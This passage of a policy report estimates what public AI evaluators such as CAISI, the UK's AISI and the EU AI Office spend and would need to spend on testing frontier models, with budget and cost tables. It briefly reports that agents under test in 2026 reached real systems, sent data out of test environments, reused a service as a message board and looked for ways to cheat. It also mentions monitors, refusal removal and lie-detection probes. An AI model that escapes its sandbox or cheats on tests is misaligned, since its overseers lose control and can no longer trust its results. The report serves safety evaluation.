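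Embedded and outside evaluators could also divide the work. Embedded evaluators are better placed to check claims that rest on internal records, such as how much of its own research a company has automated. Outside evaluators can run the tests that need only ordinary access to the model, which leaves the few places inside the company for work that can only be done there.

### The cost of a secure test environment

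The escapes of 2026 have also made cyber testing slower and more expensive. AISI had given its agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what an attacker could do with the same models. Its security team noticed the problem when unusual amounts of data left its research systems (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute said that it had made all three:

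- It controls internet access more tightly. The August plan was that testers would have to justify access instead of getting it by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.
- It monitors tests as they run. The plan was to block actions outside the task immediately.
- It has reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. The plan was to assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions.

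Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and most testing could resume that week. If the pause began on the day of the discovery, it lasted about nine weeks. At AISI's earlier estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, the length of task that the best models can complete would have grown by more than a third in that time. Some of the institute's work continued, and on 28 September it published tests of GPT-6 Astra run in simulations.

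OpenAI's shorter pause in its cyber tests did not fix the problem. The company took the compromised software service offline on 5 July, made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to use the service as a message board.

Having a second model watch each run costs little compared with paying someone to respond to its alarms. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which comes to about $874,000 a year at $100 an hour. A large institute can spread that cost over thousands of runs, but a university group can't and may have to run risky tests only while someone is watching. The person on duty also needs to know when to stop a test, as OpenAI's experience on 27 June shows.

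Developers have had to spend heavily too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. At $100 an hour, having a person spend half an hour on each run would cost about $7 million, while having a model read 200,000 tokens from each would cost about $56,000 at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price (arithmetic). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. At the same hourly rate, which is probably too low for Anthropic, their labour would cost $2.4 million every four weeks (arithmetic).

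Outside testers now bear some of the expense. Irregular mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and paused the affected evaluations. Anthropic's new rules require outside testers to use hardened environments without internet access and to monitor them continuously. Before a test begins, testers must also have the model search the environment for weaknesses under close supervision, and they must check for impossible tasks. That last check costs little compared with the other requirements, and it might have given OpenAI's agents much less reason to start looking for ways to cheat.

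AISI has released parts of its testing software, along with Transect, a free tool for following what an agent did, so smaller groups don't have to build everything themselves. But secure environments are difficult to build, even for specialists. In April, before the incident, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite measures to prevent this.

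Security measures can also make the results less realistic. A real attacker would have internet access, so a model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is. Examiners can build a simulated internet, but someone has to write and maintain it, and models that detect the simulation may behave differently.

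## Government budgets in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Governments can afford secure test environments more easily than universities. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body that examines AI models. The British body has almost nine times as much money as Congress gave the American one for 2026, but the three bodies do different jobs.

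CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests American and foreign models, develops standards, follows AI progress abroad and advises other agencies. It needs a developer's agreement to test a closed model.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department and can't order companies to do anything. It tests models before and after release, but it also studies how to keep misaligned models under control and how AI influences people. It has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers.

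The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It also promotes the use of AI in Europe.

| Body | Main work | Public money | Staff | Can require access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Testing, standards, advice to agencies | Up to $10 million for 2026, plus part of a $10 million loan | 34 new posts requested for 2027 | No |
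| AISI (UK) | Testing, safety research, grants | £66 million a year, about $88 million | More than 100 technical staff | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforcing the AI Act, promoting AI | Up to €9.08 million for outside help with model evaluation | More than 140 planned in 2024 | Yes, since August 2026 |

The European figure covers only one set of contracts, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

### What the United States spends

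For fiscal 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, "up to" $10 million of this was for CAISI, so NIST could have given the centre less.

CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for IT projects in federal agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of the loan in each of 2025 and 2026.

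That may be too generous. NIST's budget papers record a transfer of $4.3 million for IT modernisation in 2025 from the agency that runs the fund, and none for 2026. It could be the first part of the loan, but the papers don't give a more specific purpose. CAISI may also have to repay much of the money. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund has required borrowers to repay at least half of any new investment since February 2024, and has given priority to full repayment since May 2025. Under those rules, CAISI would owe between $5 million and $10 million, which is up to a full year's appropriation.

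For 2027, two official documents give different figures for the amount the administration requested. In June, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from NIST's budget office, showed CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million. The formal request, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, gives $27 million, as does IFP. The submission also contains the likely explanation:

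CAISI: $11 million + $16 million = $27 million

All AI work at NIST: $56.000 million + $0.947 million for inflation + $16.053 million for CAISI's expansion = $73.000 million

The AI programme as a whole grows by exactly $17 million, and the figure in the slides appears to be CAISI's $11 million plus that entire increase. But the increase includes an inflation adjustment for every AI project at NIST, so $27 million is the better figure for CAISI.

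NIST would use $11 million of the increase for rapid tests of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. It would create 34 posts, but it budgets for only 25 full-time years of work in 2027 because new staff would arrive during the year. The submission breaks the increase down by type of spending:

| Type of spending | Amount | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
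| Pay and benefits | $5.08 million | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | $2.96 million | 18% |
| Other services from outside government | $2.13 million | 13% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.92 million | 12% |
| Equipment | $1.83 million | 11% |
| Grants | $0.83 million | 5% |
| Everything else | $1.30 million | 8% |

In return, NIST promises eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. The number of reports is a weak measure of what the money buys, because a short comparison of public benchmark scores and a month of cyber tests would each count as one report.

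Under the administration's request, the centre would grow, but its parent, NIST, would receive $854 million, less than half its 2026 total. Much of that cut comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress had added. AI is the only NIST research area that would expand. Funding for quantum research would fall by 32% and for biotechnology by 35%.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

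Congress had not approved the increase. The House Appropriations Committee passed its version of the relevant spending bill in May, 32 to 28 along party lines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). That bill gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested.

The Senate moved more slowly. In late September its appropriators still had no agreement on overall spending, and the law firm Steptoe expected most of the work to wait until after the November elections, according to its newsletter *The Topline* (2026). A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, includes $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no separate figure for CAISI. In mid-November, the chair had not said when the committee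 would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

Meanwhile, the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began, and that the stopgap keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels. If it does the same for NIST, CAISI began fiscal 2027 funded at a rate of about $10 million a year. By IFP's accounting, the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the centre could have a third less to spend than the year before, unless it had money saved.

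A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits Congress to spend the money but doesn't provide it. The annual amount is $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027.

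The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needs. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. The committee's chairman supported a higher sum and promised to settle the amount later.

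### IFP's estimate of $84 million

IFP tried to estimate the figure that Obernolte said nobody knew. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of CAISI had given the centre, and estimated how many staff each would need. To make these estimates, it spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its results with staffing at bodies such as AISI.

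It priced two versions. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, with little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million and could do everything on the list. The administration's request for 2027 would therefore pay for roughly the limited version. The estimate for the equipped version begins with four groups of tasks:

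| Workstream | Yearly cost | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | Hiring researchers, hackathons, joint projects with the defence research agency DARPA |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Building tests for weapons risks, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | Repeated tests of American and foreign models, work with intelligence agencies |
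| Sharing findings and coordinating | $10.2 million | International standards, contact with companies, briefings |
| Total | $52.0 million | |

Only about a quarter of this pays for following AI progress and actually running tests. To the $52.0 million, IFP adds leadership and support staff, at a ratio of one for every six to ten technical employees, and then three percentages:

total = (staff + 10% overhead) × (1 + 10% for contracts and grants + 8% for compute)

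Working backwards from the totals gives the compute budgets, which IFP's text doesn't state:

- Equipped: $84 million ÷ 1.18 = $71.2 million for staff and overhead, and 8% of that is $5.7 million a year for compute.
- Limited: $26 million ÷ 1.18 = $22.0 million for staff and overhead, and 8% of that is $1.8 million a year for compute (all arithmetic).

IFP assumes a total cost of about $350,000 per employee. It starts from $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs. At that rate, staffing would work out to about 185 people at the equipped centre and about 57 at the limited one.

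Starting from $52.0 million, IFP's published ratios for support staff give a total of between $74 million and $79 million (arithmetic), slightly below its figure of "up to" $84 million. IFP keeps the full calculation in a spreadsheet, so the difference may come from staff that the text doesn't itemise.

The salary assumption makes a bigger difference. The 34 posts in NIST's request have an average salary of about $145,500, a quarter less than IFP assumes. Because every other item in the estimate is a percentage of staff costs, using NIST's average would reduce the equipped centre's budget to about $63 million (own calculation). However, CAISI might not be able to recruit the people it needs at that salary. IFP says its flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

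IFP's estimate is probably too low for later years because it assumes that a finished test "can run for many years before needing major updates". IFP therefore expects most of the work of building tests to come first, after which the engineers could move to other work. But ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Erdős both started to go out of date within months. If tests generally go out of date this quickly, much of the $24.6 million for developing them would be a permanent expense.

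### Testing the 8% assumption

Few evaluators publish enough of their accounts to show what share they spend on compute. AISI gives only a single total, and METR and Epoch AI have published the costs of particular campaigns but have not compared them with a yearly budget. NIST's submission comes closest because it separates pay from other spending.

For 25 full-time employees, IFP's method works out to about $770,000 a year for compute. NIST's requested increase includes $1.83 million for equipment, more than twice as much. Some of that equipment will be ordinary office and laboratory hardware, but CAISI could also buy cloud computing or tokens under the headings for communications and outside services. Together, equipment, communications and outside services come to $5.88 million, or 37% of the increase. The request doesn't show how much of this would go to compute, so compute's share of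 the increase could be anywhere from zero to 37%, which means it could be much larger than 8%.

IFP may also have included some computing in its figure of $350,000 per employee. It took the multiplier of 1.8 from NIST's ratio of internal running costs to salaries and left out only grants, research contracts and contracted services, so the figure seems to cover routine equipment.

IFP's method allows about $31,000 of compute per employee per year. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the METR team used tokens worth about $22,000 for each person-day on site, so an employee working at that pace would use up the year's allowance on the second day. The inquiry's $400,000 of tokens would have taken 23% of the limited centre's compute budget and 7% of the equipped one's (all arithmetic). An investigation of millions of pages of transcripts is unusual, and most staff at a centre like CAISI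 would never need so much compute, but 8% leaves little room for such cases.

A more basic weakness of the method is that compute rises only when the centre hires someone, whereas the cost of testing depends on the number of models, the length of the tasks and the price of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of testing the newest models is rising, so a centre whose staff stayed the same size would need more compute every year, but the formula would not provide it.

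Developers can fill part of the gap with free tokens, as OpenAI did for the METR team. This lowers an institute's costs but lets the developer decide how much testing its own model gets. A public body that wants to choose its own tests should probably budget for the full price and treat free tokens as a saving. Based on the evidence above, I think an equipped centre needs at least $5.7 million.

### The United Kingdom

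AISI says on its website that its funding is £66 million per financial year, with long-term commitments. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the government has backed the institute with £360 million in total. At £66 million a year, that would last about five and a half years. The newspaper counted roughly 100 employees. AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations teams, so the newspaper's figure may be low or may leave out some of those teams.

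Neither source separates compute from staff, but the pay ceiling allows a rough calculation of staff costs. Employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which happens to match the salary in IFP's estimate. If AISI's running costs followed IFP's multiplier of 1.8, 100 people at the ceiling would cost £26 million, or 40% of the budget. Two hundred would cost £52 million, leaving about £14 million for grants, contracts and compute.

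IFP's formula would put AISI's own compute spending at about £4.5 million a year (arithmetic). The institute's real needs are harder to infer because it also has resources outside its budget. It has priority access to the UK's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, and to the exascale programme, which aims to build a still larger machine. AISI values the two at more than £1.5 billion, but it shares the machines with other researchers, so its portion of the computing time would be worth far less.

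Public supercomputers are most useful for work on open-weight models, such as fine-tuning them or recording their activations. To study closed models, AISI still needs tokens from the developers, whether bought or free, no matter how many chips the government owns.

IFP argues that the United States spends too little on evaluation, saying that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the US spent the same fraction of its total government budget on evaluation as the UK does. That figure depends heavily on what counts as the government budget. If total public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion in the UK and federal spending is roughly $7 trillion in the US, the same fraction comes to about $355 million (arithmetic). A sweep of a given model also costs the same in London as in Washington, so a country five times as rich doesn't need to spend five times as much on it. The list of tasks is a better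 basis for CAISI's budget than this comparison.

AISI's £66 million is worth slightly more than the $84 million that IFP's equipped CAISI would receive, which makes the CAISI figure seem realistic for an institute with broad duties. However, AISI pays for alignment research and grants, while CAISI would spend more on standards and on advising other agencies.

### The European Union and smaller institutes

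The AI Office has much stronger powers than CAISI or AISI. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. When those documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

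When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy experts. Many of the office's staff work on legislation, research policy or support for European companies, so the total isn't comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff.

The office planned to buy some of the expertise it lacked. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a set of contracts worth up to €9.08 million and divided into six lots. Five lots cover risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and broader risks to society. The sixth is for software for testing AI agents. The maximum works out to an average of about €1.5 million per lot, or about €3 million a year for the whole package if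 the work lasts three years.

The tender came a year before the enforcement powers, so it is evidence of what the Commission expected to need, not of what it has spent since. The sum is modest compared with the earlier examples. At the prices EquiStamp's chief executive quoted, buying twenty unpublished software flaws for a new cyber benchmark could use up most of the budget of an average lot.

Contractors can build tests well, but enforcement is harder to delegate. A company facing a large fine will challenge the method, so the Commission's own staff will have to understand the evaluation well enough to defend it. Few firms are qualified, and some of them work for the developers they would be examining.

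Canada and Australia have smaller institutes. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (around $7 million) a year. Much of its work is research. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per employee, the annual budget would pay for about 20 people and leave nothing for compute. Australia announced A$29.9 million for an institute in December 2025 and opened it in 2026. Institutes of this size can't repeat AISI's whole programme for every new model, but they could take on one part of a joint test, such as checking how well safeguards work in other languages.

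### Whether money is the main limit

There is a strong argument that CAISI's budget is too small. At $350,000 each, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for tokens or chips. Keeping one person on duty at all hours to respond to alarms would take almost 9% of the budget, at the $874,000 a year estimated earlier (arithmetic). IFP adds that the government was largely unprepared when Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed a sharp rise in hacking ability. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

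In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other groups, companies and universities asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. They did not specify an amount and argued mostly from American competitiveness. IFP signed the letter, as did AI safety research groups that could gain from larger public budgets, though that is no reason to dismiss it. The letter adds support for IFP's position but no evidence for its figures.

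IFP also suggests ways to find the money without waiting for Congress. The administration could move funds from NIST's other laboratories, draw on a Commerce Department reserve for one-off expenses, or have other agencies pay CAISI for evaluations. The largest source is the laboratories' budget, about 70% of which IFP considers flexible. But the administration already wants to cut that budget from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Raising CAISI's budget from $27 million to $84 million would take another $57 million from it, or about 8% of the reduced total.

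Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which philanthropies and companies could support NIST's work. IFP intends the foundation to fund fellowships and partnerships, while Congress would still pay for the core work. If AI developers contributed, however, CAISI would be examining its own donors' products.

NIST's accounts also contain evidence that limits other than money come first. In 2025, its AI programme received $51.0 million but committed only $38.2 million of the money available to it. NIST expected to use the leftover money in 2026. The programme had 81 posts, but its staff did the equivalent of 67 full-time jobs that year. These figures show that an agency can receive an appropriation faster than it can hire people or sign contracts. However, they cover all of NIST's AI work, and the government restricted hiring in 2025, so they don't prove that CAISI had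 money to spare.

Hiring is harder because AI companies pay more than public institutes. The New York Times reports that many AISI employees turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Public institutes can recruit some people who see the work as a temporary public service, but probably not enough to double in size quickly. Civil service pay has ceilings, so raising salaries would take legal changes as well as money. The House bill's limit on expert hires could also restrict CAISI's hiring, however large its appropriation.

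Government bodies need access to a model as well as a budget to examine it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps to protect critical infrastructure, still did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI's budget helped it to act quickly, but it depended on Anthropic to grant access.

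Even AISI's access has limits. The institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. These accounts could both be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training data and procedures. In that case, AISI could measure a model's behaviour but would struggle to investigate its causes.

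Politics can also limit what a public examiner contributes. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd's office published a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under an executive order of 2 June, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share those results with developers and researchers.

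If there was a ban, it was partial or has ended, because CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. But secrecy would make a larger budget less valuable to everyone outside government, because other examiners can't check or build on unpublished results. NIST also justifies part of its requested increase by the number of reports CAISI will publish.

The main limit therefore differs by body. CAISI needs money first, since at its present size it would have trouble using better access to several developers at once. AISI would probably gain less from another £10 million than from a legal right to see training records. The AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, but it needs enough engineers to know what to request from developers and to run the models it obtains.

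## Which examinations are feasible at which budget

The examinations so far cost between nothing and tens of millions of dollars. In the table below, "measured" means the cost comes from a published bill or price per run. Costs exclude staff unless otherwise noted. Staff times are rough estimates for a team that already has working test software, except those for Kimi K2.5 and the Hugging Face inquiry, which are reported times.

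| Scale | Examination | Cost per model | Chips at once | Staff time | Access | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Arithmetic check of a training cost | Nothing (measured) | None | An hour | Published figures | Anyone can |
| | Lie-detecting probe on a model the size of DeepSeek R1 | $50–$110 (estimate) | 16 H100s | One person, 2–4 weeks | Weights or activations | Goyal and colleagues, on smaller models |
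| | Removing refusals by fine-tuning | Under $500 (measured, second-hand) | 16 H100s (estimate) | 10 hours | Weights | Independent researchers, on Kimi K2.5 |
| | Ten attempts at The Last Ones | $850 (measured) | None | One person, 1 week | API, safeguards off | AISI |
| | Autoencoder for one layer of R1 | $600–$3,100 (estimate) | 16 H100s | Two people, 2–6 months | Weights | Goodfire |
| | Nine agent benchmarks, one run each | $4,400 (measured average) | None | One person, 9 weeks | API | Kapoor and colleagues |
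| | 96 hacking tasks, five runs each | $4,800 (estimate) | None | One person, 2 weeks | API, safeguards off | AISI |
| Up to $100,000 | Five benchmarks with large token budgets | $3,000–$47,000 (estimate) | None | Two people, 1–2 months | API | McFadyen and colleagues |
| | ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and effort level | $17,000–$50,000 (measured) | None | One person, 1 week | API | ARC Prize |
| | One attempt at each of 68 unsolved Erdős problems | About $20,000 (measured) | None | Two people, 2 weeks | API | Epoch AI |
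| | Rating 400 internal work records | $20,000, all staff (estimate) | None | 200 hours | Company records | No outsider |
| | Ten training runs on hacking tasks, with tests | $68,000–$79,000 (estimate) | 16 H100s | Three people, 3–6 months | Weights | No outsider at this scale |
| Up to $1 million | 90 long programming runs (MirrorCode) | $23,000–$271,000 (estimate) | None | Two people, 1–2 months | API | Epoch AI |
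| | Autoencoders for every layer of R1, unlabelled | $200,000–$260,000 (estimate) | 16 H100s | Six to ten people, a year | Weights | Google DeepMind, on smaller models |
| | Repeated attempts at the Erdős problems | Over $220,000 (measured) | None | Two people, 1–2 months | API | Epoch AI |
| | Inquiry into an incident | $400,000 of tokens (measured) | None | Three people, 4 weeks | Company offices and transcripts | METR and Redwood Research |
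| Up to $10 million | Fine-tuning with an attacker's seven-figure budget | $1 million or more (estimate) | Not published | Five people, several months | Weights, training software | OpenAI, on gpt-oss |
| | Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training | $7.6–$9.8 million (estimate) | 2,048 H100s | A large team, several months | Training data | No outsider |
| Above $10 million | Training a frontier model from scratch to test a safeguard | $50–$100 million (estimate) | Thousands | A developer's training team | Training data and software | No outsider |

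The last row uses Hugging Face's figure for the cost of training a frontier model. The entry for removing refusals is based on *Kimi K2.5*, the machine-written summary, which credits researchers from Constellation, Brown, Imperial College London and other institutions.

Expensive examinations do not always need deep access. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on the Erdős problems and only needed to query the model. By comparison, $20,000 of labour would be enough to check how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, if outsiders could see the records.

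Most of the measured costs are for tokens. Nearly all the figures for fine-tuning and examining model internals are estimates, because few groups have published the cost of such work on a very large model. Failed attempts could easily double these estimated costs.

Most of this work needs a manageable number of chips, even with the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3's weights are a download of about 1.56 TB, according to Forkast. At 80 GB each, 24 H100s would hold them and leave about 360 GB for the text being processed. CAISI already rents newer chips to test open-weight models.

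Staff time is harder to reduce. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that Opus 4.6's best attempt at The Last Ones took about ten hours, so ten attempts run in parallel could finish within a day. A full assessment takes much longer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine capability benchmarks as well as security and safeguards. It quotes a market value from 17 July, so CAISI was still working on it a month after the model's release. Part of the work was finding the right settings, as mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt from the developer.

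### A year's programme for eight releases

Suppose a public examiner tests eight major releases a year, five closed and three open-weight. A lean programme looks for large changes in ability. A thorough one uses bigger token budgets and more repeats, fine-tunes the open-weight models and keeps money aside for one incident inquiry. All the figures in both programmes are arithmetic, based on these assumptions:

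- Tokens cost $1 per million, counting every re-reading. Long runs cost $0.85 per million for Opus 4.6 and would cost about $0.78 in the worked example for GPT-6.2 Astra.
- Automated reading of transcripts costs $2 per million tokens, GPT-6.2 Sol's input price.
- An H100 costs $3.50 an hour.
- An employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, as IFP assumes.
- The main tests already exist, and staff keep them working.
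- The examiner pays for every sweep twice, to allow for pilots, broken harnesses and repeats.

| Tests of each release | Lean | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | 96 tasks × 5 runs × 10 million tokens | 96 tasks × 20 runs × 25 million |
| Simulated network attacks | 1 network × 10 runs × 100 million | 2 networks × 96 runs × 100 million |
| Benchmarks in other fields | 300 tasks × 3 runs × 2 million | 398 tasks × 10 runs, 54.8 billion in all |
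| Long programming tasks | None | 90 runs × 1 billion |
| Simulated conversations | 100 × 2 million | 450 × 10 million |
| Automated reading of transcripts | 1,490 runs × 0.2 million | 6,632 runs × 1 million |
| Cost of one pass | $8,400 | $230,000 |
| Cost of two passes | $16,800 | $460,000 |

The thorough programme takes its 398 tasks from McFadyen and colleagues and assumes that every run uses its whole budget, although most of their runs stopped early. Making 96 attempts at each network would narrow the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way. The programming tasks allow a billion tokens per run, which is the most that a recent model used on MirrorCode, according to AISI.

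Even the thorough programme could miss rare abilities. On the Irregular task with a 1.7% success rate, 20 runs have only a 29% chance of including at least one success.

The yearly totals are:

| Yearly cost | Lean | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for eight releases | $134,000 | $3.68 million |
| Chips for three open-weight models | $25,000 | $786,000 |
| Hacking tests of ten altered versions of each open-weight model | None | $144,000 |
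| Tokens for one incident inquiry | None | $400,000 |
| Twenty unpublished software flaws for new tests | None | $1.5 million |
| Someone on duty at all hours | None | $874,000 |
| Staff | 12 people, $4.2 million | 45 people, $15.75 million |
| Total | $4.4 million | $23.1 million |

For each open-weight release, the lean programme rents 24 H100s for 100 hours, enough to remove refusals and train some probes. The thorough programme rents 24 H100s for 60 days and another 560 for three days, so that staff can fine-tune every weight of a model the size of Kimi K3. The flaws cost $75,000 each, the middle of the range that EquiStamp's chief executive quoted.

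The thorough programme costs $2.9 million per release and the lean one about $545,000. The staff numbers are the weakest assumption in these estimates because few institutes publish how many people work on each test. Two comparisons suggest that the thorough figure is realistic. IFP allows $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI and running evaluations, which pays for about 39 people. CAISI's request for 2027 works out to $3.4 million for each of its eight planned reports, although the money also covers other work.

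### What the American and British institutes could afford

The compute figures for the two institutes come from IFP's formula. The table gives AISI's own staff count instead of a calculated one.

| | People | Compute per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean programme | 12 | $0.16 million | $4.4 million |
| Thorough programme | 45 | $5.0 million | $23.1 million |
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | About 22 | About $0.7 million | Up to $10 million |
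| CAISI, 2027 request | About 59 | About $1.8 million | $27 million |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About $6.0 million | About $88 million |

CAISI could pay for the lean programme with less than half its current appropriation. It could not afford the thorough programme, whose staff alone would cost more than the centre's whole budget. The 2027 request would cover the thorough programme, but CAISI would have to spend nearly three times as much on compute as the formula allows and give up most of its other duties. AISI could pay for the thorough programme with about a quarter of its budget.

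Compute makes up about 4% of the lean programme's cost and 22% of the thorough one's. IFP's formula allocates about 7% of a centre's total budget to compute. That share is enough for short tests with few repeats, but not for the large token budgets that AISI recommends.

Rate limits could still be an obstacle. At 2 million tokens a minute, the lean tests of one release would take about five days and the thorough ones about 150. To finish the thorough tests in two weeks, the examiner would need more than 21 million tokens a minute. OpenAI gave the METR team almost 20 times that rate by its third visit.

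### If token use or prices change tenfold

A tenfold rise in token use has the same effect on the bill as a tenfold rise in price. If both rise, the bill grows a hundredfold. The totals below hold staff, chips and other expenses constant:

| Token bill | Lean total | Thorough total |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $4.2 million | $19.3 million |
| As assumed | $4.4 million | $23.1 million |
| Ten times | $5.6 million | $61.1 million |
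| A hundred times | $17.7 million | $441 million |

CAISI's 2026 budget could cover the lean programme if token costs rose tenfold, since the programme would still cost less than $10 million, but not if they rose a hundredfold (the last row). It couldn't cover the thorough programme even if tokens were free. AISI could pay for the thorough programme after a tenfold increase, but that would use about 70% of its budget and leave much less for grants and research. After a hundredfold increase, AISI could pay for only the lean programme.

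A tenfold rise in token use is quite possible. AISI's power law implies that tasks ten times as long need five to ten times the tokens. If cyber time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks needed to test the best models would become ten times as long in about 16 months. More efficient models could offset part of this rise. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, counting only tasks the models could solve.

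Token prices vary by more than a factor of ten between models. Output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens, while *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) reports a peak-hour price of $3.96 for DeepSeek V4 Pro in September. The cost of completing a task can differ even more. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for V4 Pro. Losing the prompt caching discount could also raise the cost of a long run about tenfold.

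### How far data and compute can replace access

An examiner who can't get more access to a model may be able to buy more data or computing instead. Goyal and colleagues tested this in three tasks by varying a probe's access, number of queries and size. They ran each combination 64 times, then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good results. If a curve runs from high access with little data to low access with plenty of data, an examiner can substitute one for the other.

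Their first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An examiner measuring this kind of bias should therefore spend money on queries and analysis before negotiating for internal access.

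In the test for manipulated answers, probes needed access to more than the answer; with the answer alone, they stayed at 0.5. The substituted input was similar to the real one but produced the opposite answer. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. Together, these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from perfect separation. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries per classifier.

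For lie detection, the team used transcripts in which language models told the truth or followed an instruction to deceive. Most of the gain came from the first level of access to the hidden layers, which improved the score by 0.13 on average. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without access to hidden layers but only 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

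The lie detectors also illustrate what Goyal and colleagues call an exchange rate between resources. A detector with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer scored 0.90, so access to the layer helped more than a 30-fold increase in data. If a person earning $100 an hour needed five minutes to label each transcript, labelling the other 2,900 would cost about $24,000, and the detector would still score slightly lower.

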